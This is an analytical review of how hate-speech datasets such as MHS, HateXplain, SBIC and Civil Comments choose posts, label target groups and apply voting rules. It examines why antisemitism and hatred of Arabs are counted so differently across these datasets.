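MHS labels targets in both hateful and supportive comments, but the groups rank in the same order whether all comments or only the hateful ones are counted. In the data of Islam and colleagues, that order is women, Black people, men, white people, trans people and Asian people. The gaps between groups differ considerably, though. Among all comments, 8,710 are about women and 4,491 about Black people, a ratio of almost two to one. Among hateful comments, the counts are 2,816 and 1,905, or about three to two.

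In MHS, 42% of comments about Black people are hateful, compared with 32% for women, 27% for white people, 25% for men, 21% for trans people and 20% for Asian people. A count of all comments therefore understates the share of hate aimed at Black people and slightly overstates the share aimed at trans and Asian people.

Islam and colleagues chose to study only gender and race, which leaves out religion, national origin and sexual orientation. Sachdeva and colleagues rank eight broad categories over all comments. From most to least common, these are gender, race, sexual orientation, religion, national origin, politics, disability and age. The categories contain 42 finer labels according to *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (2022), including Jewish, Muslim and immigrant. Race has eight finer labels, and "Middle Eastern" is fifth or sixth among them, because Sachdeva and colleagues put it ahead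 of Pacific Islanders in their text but behind them in their chart.

Papers also report different sizes for MHS, so a percentage is hard to interpret without its total. Sachdeva and colleagues removed about a quarter of the annotators for failing quality checks, which left 39,565 of the 50,070 comments. Islam and colleagues report starting with 135,556 comments, but this must be the number of individual ratings, because several people rated the same comment. After dropping ratings that marked a comment as unclear, they were left with 38,564 comments.

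### Free text and broad categories

SBIC has no fixed list of target groups. Annotators who found a post potentially offensive and thought it concerned a group either picked that group from suggestions or typed a name, which produced 1,414 different names. Any group can therefore appear, including Arabs and Romani people, but anyone counting targets first has to decide which names belong together. Three annotators read each post, and they agreed on exactly the same group about 80% of the time.

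Sap and colleagues chart SBIC's targets in broad categories, the three largest being gender and sexuality, race and ethnicity, and culture and origin. Muslims and Jews both fall under culture and origin, so the chart doesn't show how much of that category is antisemitism. The posts are also offensive rather than strictly hateful, and 13,934 of the 44,671 come from three joke forums on Reddit, so a group's rank partly reflects who gets joked about there.

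The Gab Hate Corpus uses broad target categories, but its annotators marked targets only in posts they judged hateful, so its labels are a cleaner record of attacks than those of MHS or Civil Comments. On the reading of Sachdeva and colleagues' figures described above, politics and ideology account for 29% of the 7,801 posts with a target, race for 22%, religion for 17%, nationality for 15%, gender for 7%, sexual orientation for 5% and disability for 3%. Politics, the largest category here, ranks sixth of eight in MHS.

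HateXplain's hateful posts also come mostly from Gab, and Jews are among their three main targets. In the Gab Hate Corpus, an antisemitic post may count under religion, race or both, so antisemitism cannot be measured from the corpus's labels. The dictionary counts of Yu and colleagues may also place such a post under either or both.

Datasets also use different names for the same group, such as "Caucasian" in one and "white" in another. Yoder and colleagues matched the labels by hand. SubData, a resource in the online toolbox of the German social science institute GESIS, puts several datasets with target labels into a common format.

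### Where Jewish people and Arabs appear

Jewish people are prominent targets in HateXplain's hateful posts. They are probably fairly common targets in SBIC, where Sap and colleagues give them as one of two examples of the third-largest category. They are rare in Civil Comments, however one counts. Two teams measuring online antisemitism, one with HateXplain and the other with Civil Comments, would reach opposite conclusions about how common it is, even if both read their data correctly.

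Arabs are not a leading target in any of these counts. HateXplain has a label for them and at least 100 posts, but they are outside the top three targets among both hateful and offensive posts. MHS has "Middle Eastern", one of its rarer racial labels. Civil Comments has no label for Arabs, so a comment about them can only go under "other race or ethnicity", or under "Muslim" if it mentions religion. Yoder and colleagues found that posts often attack Muslims and Arabs as though they were one group, so they merged the two labels. The merged group is the third largest of ten in the pool they drew from their four largest datasets, and Jews are seventh. The merger hides how many of the posts concern Arabs, so this ranking is a poor measure of hatred of Arabs who are not Muslim.

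Counts for immigrants are even harder to compare across datasets. HateXplain's label for them also covers refugees and is not one of the dataset's most common labels. Civil Comments has no such label, and in the Gab Hate Corpus an attack on immigrants would fall under nationality, together with attacks on people from a particular country.

Designers of datasets of artificial posts choose the target groups before the posts are written. For DynaHate, the dataset by Vidgen and colleagues with 34 target labels, annotators wrote posts meant to fool a classifier. Khurana and colleagues report that the annotators worked from a list of 29 identities, including Jewish people, Muslims and Muslim women, but were free to go beyond it. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) report in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* that DynaHate has 41,255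 entries, 54% of them hateful. They also describe ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about 13 minority groups.

A group can have a much larger share than usual in a dataset whose targets were chosen in advance. *PersonaHate* counts 1,167 posts about disabled people in HateBenchSet, or 15%, which is about five times their share in the Gab Hate Corpus. DIALOCONAN, a set of 3,059 partly machine-written dialogues between hateful users and staff of campaigning organisations, includes Jews and migrants among its six chosen targets. HateCheck's seven target groups include neither Jews nor Arabs, so a classifier can get a perfect score on it without recognising any antisemitic posts.

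## How platforms, keywords and collection dates select the groups

Jewish people rank near the top of HateXplain and near the bottom of Civil Comments partly because the two research teams collected posts from different platforms and in different ways. Mathew and colleagues selected both halves of HateXplain with the same list of hateful words, merged from three earlier studies, so comparing the halves shows how much the platform matters. They took 9,055 tweets from a random 1% of Twitter posts between January 2019 and June 2020, and 11,093 posts from an older Gab collection.

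Annotators judged 47% of the Gab posts hateful, compared with 8% of the tweets. They found nothing hateful or offensive in 18% of the Gab posts and 64% of the tweets. As a result, 5,227 of the 5,935 hateful posts come from Gab, and the ranking of targets depends mostly on which groups Gab's users attack.

### Antisemitism on Gab

Gab opened in August 2016 and welcomes people whom other networks have banned. It removes little besides illegal pornography, promotion of terrorism and the publication of private details. In *A Quantitative Approach to Understanding Online Antisemitism* (2018), Zannettou, Finkelstein and colleagues counted ethnic terms in Gab posts up to January 2018. For each of three words, they also checked how many posts in a random sample of 100 were hateful. Multiplying a word's count by the hateful share of its sample gives a rough number of hateful posts.

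| Word | Gab posts containing it | Hateful in the sample | Hateful posts (approximate) | Growth in posts over the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jew" | 763,329 | 42% | 321,000 | 16-fold |
| "Black" | 600,000 | 28% | 168,000 | 7-fold |
| "White" | 1,336,756 | 27% | 361,000 | 16-fold |
| All posts | 35,528,320 | | | 8-fold |

With samples of 100, each percentage could be off by about ten points, but "Jew" would probably still rank above "black". The row for "white" is harder to interpret, because a hateful post that mentions white people may well be attacking somebody else. Zannettou and colleagues did not count any word for Muslims.

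They also counted one slur for Jews, which appears in 86,000 Gab posts, and one for Black people, which appears in 134,000. If every post with a slur is treated as hateful, adding these to the hateful posts in the table gives about 407,000 posts against Jews and 302,000 against Black people. The same sum for the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, gives 1.4 million against Jews and 2.3 million against Black people. Posts that contain both the ordinary word and the slur count twice, so these totals are rough. Still, a team that collected posts from 4chan instead of Gab might well have found more hateful posts against Black people than against Jews.

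Two other studies also find a lot of antisemitism on Gab. *Online antisemitism across platforms* (2021) took 10,000 random English posts from 2020, without a keyword filter, and an automated system rated 8.5% of them antisemitic, though its errors could make the true share higher or lower. *You too Brutus! Trapping Hateful Users in Social Media* (Das, Saha and colleagues, 2021) used a program to identify hateful users on Gab and searched their posts for slurs. The main targets were Jews, Muslims and Black people, as in HateXplain's hateful posts. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Das and colleagues used Gab posts and slurs from the same series of studies as HateXplain.

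The groups targeted on Gab look quite different with another word list. *Characterizing (Un)moderated Textual Data in Social Systems* (2021) sorted hateful posts by the type of hate term they contain. On Gab, disability ranked first with 30%, followed by gender with 27%, and sexual orientation and ethnicity with over 20% each. None of the four most common terms was a slur for Jews or Muslims. Insults to women made up a larger share on Twitter than on Gab, which fits the lower rank of women among HateXplain's hateful posts. The use of Gab as a source thus explains much of the high rank of Jewish people in HateXplain, but HateXplain's word list also had to include slurs for Jews.

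### Slur lists and the groups they name

HateXplain's keyword list came from Davidson and colleagues, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2019) and an earlier study of Gab. The Davidson and Gab lists both drew on the Hatebase collection, and the Gab list also drew on Urban Dictionary, a slang dictionary written by its users. *Hate begets Hate* (2019) describes how researchers later extended the Gab list. They trained a program on Gab posts to find words that appear in similar contexts, then picked out those that could be hateful, including alternative spellings. The additions reflect Gab's vocabulary, so the longer list probably works best for the groups that Gab's users insult most often.

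Inherited lists favour groups that have well-known slurs. HateXplain's three most common targets, for example, are also the groups named by the words its annotators highlighted most. Das and colleagues warn that a slur list can miss a community entirely if hateful users attack it without slurs. A post calling refugees a burden on the health service would enter HateXplain only if it also contained a listed word.

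In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), Rahman, Balakrishnan and colleagues measured how much hate keyword filters miss. They started with a large random sample of tweets that had not been filtered by keyword. They then trained five kinds of classifier on each of five existing datasets, and collected every tweet that any of these classifiers scored above a threshold. From this pool they drew tweets at random for annotation. This method, called pooling, comes from search engine research. After quality checks they had 4,725 tweets, of which 14% were hateful.

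For every 100 hateful tweets that contained a word from a standard list of hate words and swear words, Rahman and colleagues found 14.6 that did not. A filter based on that list would have missed about one hateful tweet in eight. The same ratio is 10.4 per 100 in the dataset of Founta and colleagues, who combined random sampling with keywords. Rahman and colleagues put it at zero for four keyword datasets, reasoning that a filtered dataset contains no hate without the filter's words. The zero is probably wrong for one of the four, Waseem and Hovy's, because their search terms included the names of online campaigns, which a list of hate words would not contain.

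Rahman and colleagues do not say which groups the filter misses most, but both of their examples are political. One tweet mocks Republicans and the other mocks liberals, and neither contains a slur. Classifiers also do worse on hateful tweets without a listed word. A version of BERT, a widely used language model, caught 65 of the 119 hateful test tweets with a listed word but only four of the 15 without one, though 15 tweets are too few for a precise estimate.

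Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that pooling does not remove the influence of older datasets. A tweet attacking a group that none of the five datasets covers may score low with every classifier and never reach an annotator. Their alternative, active learning, trains a classifier on a handful of labelled tweets, uses it to pick what people label next, and retrains it after each new label. In a simulation, active learning found about 80% of the hateful tweets with half the annotation work, but the simulation searched only tweets that pooling had already selected.

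### Other ways of searching

The targets change again when researchers search for something other than slurs. *Analyzing the Targets of Hate in Online Social Media* (2016), by Silva and colleagues, looked for phrases in which "I hate" is followed by a group. On both Twitter and Whisper, an app for anonymous posts, the three leading categories were race, behaviour and physical traits. The last two include hate toward stupid people and fat people, whom most slur lists and label lists leave out. Mathew and colleagues write that HateXplain's leading targets agree with these results, but the two clearly agree only on race.

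Ordinary search words can also tie a group to a topic. Waseem and Hovy searched for 17 terms that they expected to turn up abuse, and Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that many of the resulting sexist tweets complain about female football commentators. "Commentator", "football" and "announcer" are therefore among the words most strongly associated with abuse in that dataset. A classifier that Wiegand and colleagues trained on it flagged 70% of 500 random tweets mentioning football or sport, although at most 5% were abusive. The dataset has thousands of examples of sexism, but a large part of them concern one kind of complaint, so their number overstates how broadly the dataset covers sexism.

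The problem is similar for Jewish people in a dataset by Warner and Hirschberg. "Hollywood" and the name of an American broadcaster are among the words that best predict abuse in it, because of the conspiracy theory that Jews control the media. Almost 80% of the dataset's 256 uses of the word "Jew" are in abusive posts, so a classifier trained on it gets few examples of non-abusive posts about Jews.

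Ousidhoum and colleagues (2020) proposed two measures of selection bias for hate-speech datasets in several languages. According to the survey *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), the measures use how similar in meaning a dataset's topics are, and the words that researchers commonly use to search for hate. They don't rely on labels, which differ between datasets, so they can compare a dataset with target labels to one with only a yes-or-no label. Because they concern topics and search words, they cannot replace a count of targets.

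Researchers can also search for a type of sentence instead of slurs or topics. For a dataset published in 2022, Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer looked for tweets in which gay people, Jews, Muslims or women are the subject of a negative verb. This finds stereotypes that contain no slur, but it limits the dataset to those four groups. In *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias* (2025), Parent, Georgiades and colleagues trained three simple classifiers on this dataset and tested them on more varied tweets. F1 fell by 15 to 21 points. Some of the loss came from unfamiliar groups, but even on the original four groups the best classifier scored 65, compared with 74 on the original dataset. A classifier trained on one type of sentence about a group can therefore do worse on other kinds of attack on the same group.

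### A few accounts behind many posts

A dataset can contain thousands of posts about a group that were written by very few people. Wiegand and colleagues found that one account wrote 1,915 of the racist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's data, or 99%. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets (1,320 and 948). Rahman and colleagues cite a separate analysis in which the most frequent author of racist tweets wrote 96% of them and the most frequent author of sexist tweets wrote 44%.

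The name of the main racist account is an insult to Islam. The "racist" label in this dataset therefore probably reflects mostly one person's hostility to Muslims, and little hatred of Black people or Jews. A classifier can also score well by recognising that person's style and favourite subjects. Wiegand and colleagues advise researchers to limit the number of posts from any one author. In Rahman and colleagues' dataset, only seven of the 9,534 users have more than two tweets.

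*Spread of hate speech in online social media* (2018) finds that hateful users are 0.3% of Gab's users but produce almost a fifth of its content. If researchers sample Gab posts without limiting the number per author, they will over-represent the groups these users target most. HateXplain replaces usernames with a placeholder in its published posts, so readers cannot check how many people wrote them.

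ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) introduced the Implicit Hate Corpus, a collection of tweets that convey hate indirectly, in *Latent Hatred*. They chose accounts from the eight largest ideologies on a list of American hate groups compiled by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation. Four of these ideologies are white supremacist (Ku Klux Klan, neo-Nazi, racist skinhead and white nationalist), one is Black separatist, and three are defined by hostility to Muslims, LGBT people and immigrants respectively. For each ideology, they downloaded everything the three most-followed accounts posted from 2015 to 2017. This produced 4.7 million tweets, many from accounts that Twitter later banned.

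They then narrowed the collection in three steps:

- They found the 25 nouns, adjectives and hashtags most typical of each ideology and kept tweets containing at least one of them.
- They ran a classifier based on the data of Davidson and colleagues and removed every tweet that it called offensive.
- They removed any remaining tweet with a word from Hatebase or from a list of swear words.

The last two steps reverse keyword sampling by using hate words to exclude tweets. Crowd workers then labelled 4,909 tweets as implicit hate, 933 as explicit hate and 13,291 as not hateful. Only 3% of the hateful tweets contain profanity, compared with 70% of those from Davidson and colleagues.

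The accounts limit which groups appear. Separate accounts are devoted to attacking Muslims, LGBT people and immigrants, while attacks on Jews and Black people probably come mostly from the white supremacist accounts. No ideology on the list is defined by hatred of women or disabled people, so attacks on them appear only when these accounts happen to make them. Each ideology also gets three accounts regardless of its size, although anti-immigrant groups are 2% of the organisations on the list and Black separatist groups 27%. ElSherief and colleagues call the sample representative, but at most it represents leading American hate groups, not Twitter users in general. Cheremetiev and colleagues used the corpus in 2025 as one of four test collections for implicit hate.

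### MHS and reweighting

A dataset can contain plenty of hate without excluding any group in advance, if every post has some chance of selection. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, describe how the makers of MHS did this. They estimated how likely each comment was to refer to an identity group and how hateful it was likely to be. With these two scores they sorted the comments into five bins:

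1. comments that probably mention no group
2. comments that mention a group and have a low hate score, which may be supportive
3. comments that mention a group and have a middling score
4. comments that mention a group and have a high score
5. comments that mention a group and have a very high score, which may be violent

The researchers drew heavily from the second, fourth and fifth bins and lightly from the first and third. They also fixed the platform shares at 40% Reddit, 40% Twitter and 20% YouTube. These shares don't match usage. Pew Research Center surveys found that 73% of American adults used YouTube at the time, while 22% used Twitter and 11% used Reddit.

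Because the researchers control how often they draw from each bin, they can correct for uneven sampling afterwards by weighting each comment by one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose a platform has 100,000 comments, and a program rates 1,000 of them as likely to be hateful. If researchers label 500 of these, each one counts as two comments. If they label 990 of the other 99,000, each of those counts as 100.

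| | Attacks on women | Attacks on disabled people | Share against disabled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found among the 500 "likely" comments | 150 | 50 | 25% |
| Found among the 990 others | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| Plain total | 152 | 53 | 26% |
| Reweighted total | 500 | 400 | 44% |

The program in this example is poor at recognising hatred of disabled people, so a plain count greatly understates it. Reweighting corrects this but makes the estimate less precise. The three attacks on disabled people found among the other comments account for 300 of the estimated 400, and one more would add another 100.

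In a keyword sample, weighting each post by one divided by its chance of selection cannot correct for posts without a listed word, because their chance of selection is zero. Nobody can tell from the labelled posts alone how many attacks the filter left out, or which groups they targeted.

The MHS percentages from Islam and colleagues come from unweighted counts, so they describe the enriched sample and not the three platforms. For instance, 42% of the sample's comments about Black people are hateful, but that share depends partly on how many neutral comments the researchers left out. Even reweighted figures would describe only the comments the researchers had gathered before sampling.

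### Datasets about one group

Some researchers avoid the question of balance between groups by studying only one. *Subverting the Jewtocracy* (Chandra, Sanchawala and colleagues, 2021) collected posts from Twitter and Gab that had both text and an image. Each post had to contain a word from a list that combined slurs for Jews with neutral words such as "Jewish", "Hebrew" and "Israeli". The neutral words were meant to bring in harmless posts, so that a classifier could be trained on these as well as antisemitic ones.

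| | Twitter | Gab |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 3,102 | 3,509 |
| Antisemitic | 1,428 (46%) | 1,877 (53%) |
| Political, such as claims of Jewish control of governments | 45% | 39% |
| Racial, including Holocaust denial | 34% | 47% |
| Economic | 13% | 6% |
| Religious | 9% | 8% |

The last four rows are shares of the antisemitic posts. The 46% and 53% are poor measures of how common antisemitism is on either site, because they depend on the mix of slurs and neutral words. The difference in type is more informative. Racial antisemitism is the largest category on Gab and political antisemitism the largest on Twitter, so a classifier trained on one site would learn from a different kind of hatred of the same group than one trained on the other.

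An English Twitter dataset by Jikeli and colleagues (2023) uses the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism. According to *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026), the dataset's guidelines separate antisemitic posts from related ones, such as news reports and Holocaust remembrance. Its labels are mainly yes or no, so it is less useful for studying different forms of antisemitism.

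Mustafa, Dupart and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse*, gathered 63,628 posts from 2024 and 2025 by searching fringe platforms for chosen terms. They began with a few insulting distortions of the words "Muslim" and "Islam", some of which had turned up during earlier work on antisemitism, and annotators found more while labelling. 4chan supplied 85% of the posts, Gab 4% and a forum for "incels", men who blame women for their lack of relationships, 3%, so the dataset is mostly a sample of one site's language about Muslims. It would not include an attack on Arabs that used none of the search terms, even one posted on the same site.

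Mustafa and colleagues also report that Perspective, Google's tool for rating comments, tends to give Islamophobic posts higher toxicity scores than antisemitic ones. The search terms may have caused some of the difference. Their terms for Muslims are mostly insults, whereas the antisemitic posts came from a search for coded terms, which can be ordinary words such as "control".

### Events and collection dates

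Hate toward a group rises and falls with the news, so the collection period also affects how the groups rank. Zannettou and colleagues found that antisemitic content on Gab and 4chan rose sharply after major political events, sometimes more than doubling. Between Gab's launch and January 2018, posts containing "Jew" grew twice as fast as posts overall, and posts containing a slur for Jews grew more than seven times as fast. Posts containing "black" grew slightly more slowly than posts overall. A sample from Gab's first months would therefore contain a smaller share of antisemitic posts than one from a year later.

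Das and colleagues traced the change month by month from October 2016 to June 2018. Jews, Muslims and Black people received similar numbers of hateful posts until July 2017, after which Jews and Black people received slightly more than Muslims. Hate against Jews jumped in August 2017, when hashtags about the far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, were spreading. In December 2016, a hashtag calling for a ban on Islam spread, possibly in response to the attack on a Berlin Christmas market. *From Welcome New Gabbers to the Pittsburgh Synagogue Shooting* (2019) also found that antisemitic language on Gab grew more intense in the period before a Gab user attacked a synagogue in October 2018.

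HateXplain's Gab posts and tweets are from different years, so differences in the news may partly explain why 47% of the Gab posts and 8% of the tweets are labelled hateful. But a gap that large is hard to explain by dates alone.

Collection dates can affect which groups a dataset covers, because hostility toward particular groups can rise around major events. *The Effect of Extremist Violence on Hateful Speech Online* (2018) followed more than 150 million Twitter and Reddit messages around Islamist and Islamophobic attacks in Western countries, and found that such attacks tend to increase the number of messages directly calling for violence. *Hate speech and hate crimes* (2023) found that negative tweets on topics related to Black and LGBTQ+ people peaked around major events, though negative tweets are only a rough measure of hate. Some researchers deliberately collect data about a single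 event. Burnap and Williams (2014) built a dataset from tweets about the murder of Lee Rigby, a British soldier killed in London by two Islamist extremists. Hostility to Muslims is a likely theme in those tweets, whatever people were posting about other groups that month.

The most-used datasets with target labels are several years old. HateXplain's latest tweets are from June 2020, and annotators finished labelling MHS in September 2019. Both predate the Hamas attacks on Israel of 7 October 2023, after which civil-society monitors reported a turning point in online antisemitism, with open celebration of violence against Israeli civilians. A classifier trained only on these datasets has been trained on no examples of that language.

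## How label lists and voting rules decide which groups are recorded

A dataset can include a post attacking Arabs without recording Arabs as the target. Researchers can record that target only if their label list has an entry for Arabs and enough annotators choose it. Label lists and voting rules differ between datasets, so the same post can be recorded as an attack on different groups, or on no group.

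### Arabs and Jews in five label lists

Of the five datasets compared below, only HateXplain has a fixed label for Arabs. Mathew and colleagues put that label under race, alongside those for African, Asian, Caucasian and Hispanic people.

MHS annotators first chose from eight broad categories, including race, religion and national origin. Those who ticked race then saw a second list of specific groups. In the lists Sachdeva and colleagues print, the closest entry to "Arabs" is "Middle Eastern". That label also covers Iranians and Turks, and an annotator might not think of it for Moroccans. Annotators could instead pick a country under national origin, or type an answer under "other" in the race list. One of the sample comments Kennedy and colleagues use to illustrate mild bias treats the fact that some people are Arabs as a sufficient explanation, yet their annotators had no "Arabs" label.

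For Civil Comments, Borkan and colleagues list race labels for Black, white and Latino people and for "other race or ethnicity". Their list omits a label for Asian people that Reyero Lobo and colleagues show is in the released data. Neither the list nor the data has a label for Arabs, so comments about them share the "other" label with comments about Indigenous or Romani people, and nobody can count them separately. Borkan and colleagues also chose some of the comments that raters saw by using models trained on earlier rounds of identity labelling. These models were trained to recognise the groups on the list, so they were probably less likely to pick out a comment that mentioned only Arabs.

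The table below shows how five datasets would treat three invented posts. One calls Arabs thieves, one thanks a town's Arab doctors, and one attacks Jews as a race.

| Dataset | Calls Arabs thieves | Thanks Arab doctors | Attacks Jews as a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | "Arabs" | "Arabs" | "Jewish", under religion |
| MHS | "Middle Eastern", or a country | "Middle Eastern", or a country | "Jews", under religion, if the annotator ticks religion |
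| Civil Comments | "other race or ethnicity" | "other race or ethnicity" | "Jewish", under religion |
| SBIC | a name the annotator picks or types | no group | a name the annotator picks or types |
| Gab Hate Corpus | race, nationality or both | no group | race, religion or both |

HateXplain, MHS and Civil Comments all put their label for Jewish people under religion. This matters most in MHS, where annotators saw the list of religions only if they had ticked religion. Much antisemitism is racial, so an annotator might tick only race for a post about Jewish blood. That annotator would not see the entry "Jews" and could record the target only by typing it under "other". Civil Comments raters answered separate questions about religion and race, so they were less likely to miss the entry.

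Some distinctions are lost even when annotators can choose several labels. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that the MHS question did not distinguish an attack on a Black woman from separate attacks on a Black person and a woman, since both get the labels "Black" and "women". Anyone studying hatred of Black women in particular would have to read the posts again.

### Fixed lists and free text

SBIC annotators could type any name not on their starting list, so SBIC's labels can be more specific than those from a fixed list. In one example from Sap and colleagues, a joke about the names of Korean musicians is labeled as targeting "Korean folks". HateXplain and Civil Comments would have recorded the same joke under Asians.

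Annotators may still overlook groups that are not on the starting list, because typing a name takes more effort than clicking an option. *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness* (2024) describes a handful of SBIC posts for which classifiers named the right target group and the corpus had the wrong one. The right groups were not among the ready-made options, and the paper suggests that annotators disregarded them because of the extra typing. It also judges such cases to be very few. The evidence is thin because it comes from posts that the researchers happened to inspect.

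For each group they chose, SBIC annotators also had to write two to four stereotypes that the post implied. An annotator paid by the task therefore had a reason to stop after one group. Sap and colleagues do not test whether this happened.

### Mentions and targets in practice

The invented post about Arab doctors has a group label in three of the five datasets, although it attacks nobody. Users of these datasets have to separate attacks from mere mentions on their own, and some do not try. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), a study of how raters' identities affect their judgements, sampled 8,500 Civil Comments posts that mention Black people and 8,500 that mention LGBTQ people, as a stand-in for discussions within and about these groups. It added 8,500 "identity-neutral" comments by leaving out those labelled with either group, so a comment about Muslims or Arabs could count as neutral.

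*Detecting Unintended Social Bias in Toxic Language Datasets* (2022) recorded the actual targets of biased comments in Civil Comments. Of the existing labels, only the one for identity attacks helped find biased comments, so the researchers used it to filter the data. Annotators then marked who each comment was biased against and what it implied. They found 4,325 biased comments and used 120 different terms for the targets. One comment has the targets "liberals" and "women", with a note that the prejudice is against liberal women, a combination that separate labels would lose. Recording the targets took a second round of annotation, which covered only comments already flagged in the first.

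HateXplain is ambiguous about whether its labels record the groups a post mentions or the groups it targets. Mathew and colleagues write in their introduction that annotators selected the communities "mentioned in the post", but they describe the task itself as deciding which groups the speech was targeting. Annotators also chose groups for normal posts, where the label can only be a mention. Restricting the data to hateful posts removes most of this ambiguity, but a hateful post can still mention a group that it does not attack.

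### What a voting rule does to a label

Suppose three annotators read a post that attacks Hindus, and each has a 60% chance of marking Hindus as the target, independently of the others. The chance that the label survives depends on the rule:

- If any one vote is enough, it is 1 − 0.4³, or 94%.
- If two of the three must agree, it is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or 65%.
- If all three must agree, it is 0.6³, or 22%.

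HateXplain uses the two-of-three rule. The same calculation for groups that are harder or easier to recognise gives the following results.

| Rule | Each annotator marks the group 30% of the time | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 66% | 94% | over 99% |
| Two of three | 22% | 65% | 97% |
| All | 3% | 22% | 73% |

The voting rule therefore affects how groups rank as well as how many labels are kept. Suppose three annotators vote independently on 1,000 attacks on each of two groups, and each annotator recognises 90% of the attacks on the first group and 30% of those on the second. Under "any", the dataset records about 1.5 times as many attacks on the first group. Under "two of three" it records 4.5 times as many, and under "all" 27 times as many. Recognition rates are likely to be closer to 30% for posts about Jews that rely on coded language, and closer to 90% for posts with a well-known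 slur. Real annotators tend to miss the same difficult posts, so the gaps between the rules are smaller in practice.

Strict voting rules reduce the number of wrong labels. Suppose that 100 posts in a set of 10,000 attack Hindus, and that three annotators, working independently, each recognize 60% of those attacks and mistakenly mark Hindus in 1% of the other posts. If one annotator's mark is enough to record the group, the dataset would have about 94 correct labels and 294 wrong ones. If two of the three must agree, it would have about 65 correct labels and three wrong ones. For a rare group, a lenient rule can produce more wrong labels than correct ones, so majority voting is a reasonable compromise even though it misses about a third of the real attacks.

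A label can also miss the threshold by one vote. A Civil Comments post about the Catholic Church says that the subject of homosexuality brings out the worst in some traditionalists. Four of the ten raters marked it as mentioning gay people, but Reyero Lobo and colleagues required half, so the post has no such label in their analysis. They also pooled votes by category, which makes the rule more lenient. If three of ten raters choose "Muslim" and two others choose "Jewish", the post counts as being about religion, although neither religion has half the votes.

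### The 100-post minimum

After voting, Mathew and colleagues analysed only the ten groups with at least 100 posts, which left out Buddhists, Christians, Hindus, men, heterosexual people and Indigenous people. They tested classifiers for bias against those ten, so their tests cannot show whether a classifier wrongly flags harmless posts about Hindus or Indigenous people.

The minimum of 100 posts counts only posts that have passed the vote, so annotator disagreement can remove a group from the dataset's labels. If HateXplain had 150 posts about a group and each annotator recognised the group 60% of the time, about 97 posts would keep the label and the group would drop out. With 90% recognition, about 146 would keep it and the group would stay. A group can fall below 100 because few people attack it on Twitter and Gab, because the search words missed it, or because annotators did not agree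 on it. The published figures do not separate these causes.

Borkan and colleagues use a similar cut-off, reporting classifier results only for identities with more than 100 short comments because scores from small samples are unreliable.

### Four ways of assigning groups in MHS

MHS is released with every annotator's answers, so each research team that reuses it writes its own voting rule. Sachdeva and colleagues trained their models on the share of annotators who marked each group, without applying a threshold. If one annotator in four marked religion, the training value for religion was 0.25. They used majority votes only to score the models.

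Other teams set thresholds, and the conditions in three recent papers show how much these matter.

| Paper | Agreement required | Other conditions | Comments that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casula and Tonelli | at least half choose the same broad category | none on hatefulness | 35,195 of 35,243 |
| *Rating the Raters* | at least 75% choose the same group | at least four annotators | 5,990 of 50,070 |
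| Silcock and Löwe | all choose religion | average hate score above 1 | 611 of 39,565 |
| Silcock and Löwe | all choose the same religion | average hate score above 1 | 534 of 39,565 |

Agreement explains only part of the drop, and the rows are not steps in a single process. Casula and Tonelli count a comment if it has any of seven categories. *Rating the Raters* also excludes every comment with fewer than four annotators. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026), a study of how to train classifiers for rare kinds of post, looks only for hate against religious groups.

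The agreement threshold alone can change how often a group is recorded. If a comment has four annotators and each has a 60% chance of marking a group, the label is kept 82% of the time under Casula and Tonelli's rule, 48% under the 75% rule, and 13% if all four must agree.

The last two rows of the table show comments lost because annotators disagreed. In 611 comments with a high enough hate score, every annotator agreed that religion was the target. Silcock and Löwe dropped 77 of these (13%) because the annotators did not all pick the same religion. The remaining 534 include 231 that target Muslims. The test set, a fifth of the data, has 26 that target Jews, which suggests about 130 in the whole corpus. Even these counts may overstate the smaller groups, because a comment that targets several religions counts only toward the one with the fewest comments.

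Their rule also keeps comments that only some annotators, or none, marked as religious, and uses them as examples of what the classifier should not flag. If two of three annotators marked an attack on Muslims as religious and the third marked it only as racial, the classifier is trained not to flag it. This may be one reason why their classifiers were right about fewer than a fifth of the comments they flagged, whatever the training method.

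A rule that requires all annotators to mark a group can depend on very few people. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), a study of how language models can supplement human labels, sampled 3,000 MHS comments, each with one to five votes on whether it was hateful. There were 7,082 votes in total, or about 2.4 per comment. The same annotators also marked the targets, so the number of opinions about each comment's target is probably similar. If each annotator independently has a 60% chance of marking a group, the label passes an "all" rule 60% of the time with one annotator, 36% with two and 8% with five. A unanimity rule therefore favours comments with the fewest annotators, about which researchers have the least information.

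### Published agreement on targets

Dataset papers usually report how well annotators agreed on whether a post is hateful, and less often how well they agreed on its target. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Sachdeva and colleagues report alpha for seven of the eight broad target categories in MHS.

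| Target category in MHS | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Religion | 0.80 |
| Disability | 0.74 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.72 |
| Gender | 0.71 |
| Race | 0.67 |
| National origin | 0.57 |
| Age | 0.34 |

Their main text gives the range as 0.6 to 0.75, which does not match the full list. Agreement is better on religion than on race, so annotators probably chose the entry for Jews more consistently than the one for Middle Eastern people. This is a guess, because the paper has no figures for the finer labels. The figure for age is low partly because the label is rare. Alpha tends to be low when nearly all answers are the same. Sap and colleagues note this about a different question, on which their annotators agreed 94% of the time but alpha was only 0.17.

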